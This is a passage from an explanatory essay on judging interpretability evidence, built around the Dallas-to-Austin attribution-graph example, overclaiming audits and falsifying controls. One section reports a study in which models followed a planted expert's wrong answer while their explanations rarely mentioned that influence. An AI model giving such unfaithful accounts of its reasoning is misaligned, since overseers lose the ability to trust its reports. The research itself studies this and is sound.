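- The second sees an altered graph with the same number of boxes and arrows, but with some labels exchanged or some signs reversed.
- The third sees no graph.

If the first group predicts better than the third, readers learn something about the model from the graphs that they couldn't have guessed. The second group tests whether people can recognise a bad graph. If its members predict worse than people with no graph but are as confident as those with the true one, then readers can't rely on their confidence to judge whether a figure is right.

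Each prediction needs two scores, one against what the graph implies and one against what the model did. With the graph for 36 + 59, a reader who predicted 92 when "ends in 9" was reversed would have followed the detailed account correctly but been wrong about the model, which answered 91. The two scores would distinguish people who misread a graph from those who read it correctly and were still wrong about the model.

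The trial would not have to be very large. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct, at the usual 5% significance threshold, requires about 350 independent answers in each group. Eighteen readers per group with 20 graphs each would provide 360, but answers from the same person or about the same graph tend to be alike, so the number of readers would have to be higher. Adding graphs would also be better than showing the same few to more people. Colin and colleagues found in a pilot for their study that testing more features made the results more stable than testing each feature more often.

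## Which wording does the evidence support?

A reader usually meets an explanation figure together with a sentence about it, and the sentence can claim more than the figure supports. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Someone could describe this result in at least three ways:

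- Texas features are active when the model answers this question.
- Replacing the Texas features changes the answer.
- The model generally finds capitals by working out the state first.

### Three claims about Dallas

The graph is good evidence that the features are active, since it records which ones fired on this prompt. The label "Texas" is less certain, because the researchers chose it and decided which features to group under it, and one of those features responds to law and government in Texas. The graph also can't show whether the features fire whenever a text mentions Dallas, even if the state is irrelevant. Sentences about the city's weather would test that.

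The graph only predicts that replacing the features changes the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues tested that prediction in the original model. They found a group of California features in the graph for a similar prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't have adjusted them to fit the result. The swap also makes the label "Texas" more credible, because the answer changed to the capital of the state whose features they activated.

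The answer "Sacramento" is better evidence than a fall in the probability of "Austin" alone would have been. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran similar swaps on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with swaps of randomly chosen features. For three of their four kinds of question, swapping random features suppressed the original answer more than swapping the labelled ones did, but rarely produced the intended new answer.

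The swap doesn't show how much the original answer depended on Texas. The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas features to Austin features, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route coexists with a shortcut. Suppose "Austin" has a score of 4, with 1 point through Texas and 3 directly from Dallas. Removing the Texas features leaves 3. If the California features normally add 1 point to "Sacramento", injecting them at four times their usual strength adds 4, and the answer changes to "Sacramento" even though the Texas step supplied only a quarter of the original score. In the real experiments, some swaps with places other than US states needed a larger injection.

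The graph and the swap give little evidence about how the model generally finds capitals. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs and say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Supporting a general claim requires testing many prompts, which other researchers have since done on smaller models.

Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions of the same form for Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Their automated method found a group of features for the state or country in 97 of the graphs. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the correct answer more likely.

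Birardi and Paulo tried all 2,450 swaps between the 50 US states and redirected the model to the intended capital in 72.8% of them. Random features from the same layers succeeded in 0.7%, and features chosen only for their influence in the graph succeeded in 4.2%. However, the 72.8% counts a swap as successful if any combination of city, state and capital features worked, after a search for the right strength. Some of the capital features directly promote the new capital's name, so success with them is little evidence about the state step. Swapping only the state features, at one fixed strength, worked in 24.1% of cases, which is still far more than random features achieved even with a search.

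Arora and colleagues found a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered a group of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7%, but it remained the most likely answer. The probability was over 96% when they steered several other groups.

These results support the claim that Gemma 2 2B usually has active features for the state on questions like this, and that changing those features often changes the answer. They don't establish the same for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they don't cover questions that ask directly for the capital of Texas, where the model has no state to work out.

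### How often published claims go too far

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) measures how often papers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. It uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual claim is about what the output would have been in a particular case if something inside the model had been different. The table gives examples from the paper's coding rules, with the Dallas result worded for each rung.

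| Rung | Methods | Wording | Dallas version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, records of which features fire | "correlates with", "activates on" | Texas features activate on this prompt |
| Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" | Texas features causally affect the answer |
| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" | This is the circuit that computes the capital |

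The ladder doesn't measure how widely a claim applies. A successful swap supports "Texas features causally affect the answer," but "state features causally affect the model's answers about capitals" needs much more evidence, even though it uses the same verb.

The sample was 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, published between 2021 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and coded the claims with human oversight, and the researchers had 43 of them checked against the original papers. Of the 185 claims that received a score, 53.5% used wording on a higher rung than their method (95% confidence interval roughly 44 to 63%). Most of these were one rung too high, typically because a paper described an intervention as having found "the circuit". The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement.

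This figure depends heavily on how a coder reads a few common words. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the", the rate fell to 47%. They call 47 to 54% the robust range, but seven language models that repeated the coding from a fixed prompt gave rates from 34 to 66%. Agreement on the strength of the wording was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

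Joshi and colleagues also coded "may encode" as "encodes", to measure what a hurried reader might conclude. Lindsey and colleagues write that in the Dallas example "the model performs genuine two-step reasoning internally". The coding rules put "performs" on the top rung and most interventions on the middle one, so this would probably count as a gap, even though the same sentence limits the claim to one example and mentions the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues say their result is not evidence that the findings in these papers are wrong.

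In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal claim. For the Dallas swap, one such assumption is that the injected California features don't open a pathway the model normally leaves unused. Lin and Liu deliberately chose ten papers covering several methods, and a single coder examined them. None had a section dedicated to these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a performance score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as if it established the cause, and another three partly did so.

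Two people then independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed a section in the body of a paper. The larger audit therefore adds little to the ten-paper result on this point. The audit found that between 19 and 26 papers substituted a score for an argument about causes, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the exact counts depend on the coding rules. The coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, because they differed over whether an informal remark about limitations was enough.

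A missing section is also a crude measure of carelessness. One of the ten papers, Makelov and colleagues' work on dormant pathways, is entirely about how such an assumption can fail.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu propose five requirements for papers that make causal claims. Applied to Dallas, they might look like this:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal. "Replacing Texas features changes the answer" is, and "Texas features are active" is not.
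2. Name the strategy that supports it, here a swap of features in the original model.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them. They would include the one about unused pathways, and another that the Texas group contains the features that matter for the state.
4. For each core assumption, report a test, show how the conclusion changes if the assumption is false, or say what result would count against it. For example, the researchers could check whether the injected features produce activations that never occur on ordinary prompts.
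5. Discuss what remains if an assumption fails. If the swap had opened an unused pathway, the researchers would still know how to change the answer, but not how the model normally reaches it.

### Choosing a control that could refute the claim

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes that researchers compare every favourable experimental result with a control that is as similar as possible but contains no information about the variable in question, and count only the difference as evidence. The last column of the table adapts the controls to Dallas.

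| Inference | Control | Dallas version |
|---|---|---|
| A few components produce most of the effect, so the model uses the variable there | Other components of the same kind, from the same layers and with similar general importance | Swap equally influential features that have nothing to do with states |
| Copying activations from another run changes the output, so their content caused the change | Activations from a run with a different value of the variable, and from neutral text of the same length | Use Florida features, which should give "Tallahassee" and not "Sacramento" |
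| A direction predicts the variable, so the model uses it | A direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels, or a random one that matches the typical spread of activations | Fit a direction for states to shuffled state names |

Birardi and Paulo's experiment covers much of the first two rows. They matched one set of controls by layer and another by influence, and each of their 2,450 swaps had to produce a particular capital.

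Eftekharizadeh developed the standard to study how models explain their own answers. Each model received a multiple-choice question and a statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The statement made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the models still used the expert's opinion internally when they wrote the explanations.

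Copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage shifted the measured output by 0.194. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on what the expert had said.

In another test, Eftekharizadeh found directions that predicted the expert's choice very accurately, and removing them affected the explanation more than removing random directions did. Directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the largest such effect. The standard requires the upper end of the confidence interval for this share to be below 50%, so the result failed. It would have passed if random directions had been the only control.

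A failure means only that the experiment hasn't established the claim, because the model might use the variable in a way the experiment didn't test. Passing isn't enough to establish the claim either. One test on a fourth model met the standard, but the real and control interventions changed the activations by different amounts, which could explain the result.

### Objections to stricter rules

One objection is that researchers in the field already know what their words mean. Joshi and colleagues accept that many use "encodes" informally for "is decodable from", and that "the circuit" may just mean the circuit a paper found. Their coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. If even the audit's designers use the word in both ways, its presence in a paper is weak evidence of an exaggerated claim.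 This inconsistency is also a good reason to choose a clearer word when readers may come from outside the field.

Another concern is early work, where Lindsey and colleagues argue that the hardest part is often thinking of the right hypothesis. Requiring a full set of controls before anyone could publish a surprising graph would delay the people best placed to test it. Lin and Liu answer that their rules apply only to causal claims, so an exploratory paper can describe what it found without following them.

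Reporting rules can also create a false impression of rigour. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for the field to develop guidelines for auditing its experiments. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later showed that each was partly right and that their methods weren't comparable. But Lan, Oozeer and colleagues warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality, and recommend minimal guidelines that researchers can revise. They also expect exhaustive tests of the largest models to be too expensive.

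Automated annotation weakens the objection that testing a claim on more prompts takes too much time or money. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate of one to two hours to annotate a graph by hand, so their 100 questions about capitals would have taken 100 to 200 hours. Their automated method costs about five cents for a graph of that size, or about $5 for all 100. The method isn't reliable for every task. For example, its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known mechanism.

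Narrowing a claim's wording may make it longer, but it requires no further experiments. For example, "Claude finds capitals by working out the state first" can be narrowed to "Swapping Texas features for California features changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to this prompt from Austin to Sacramento".
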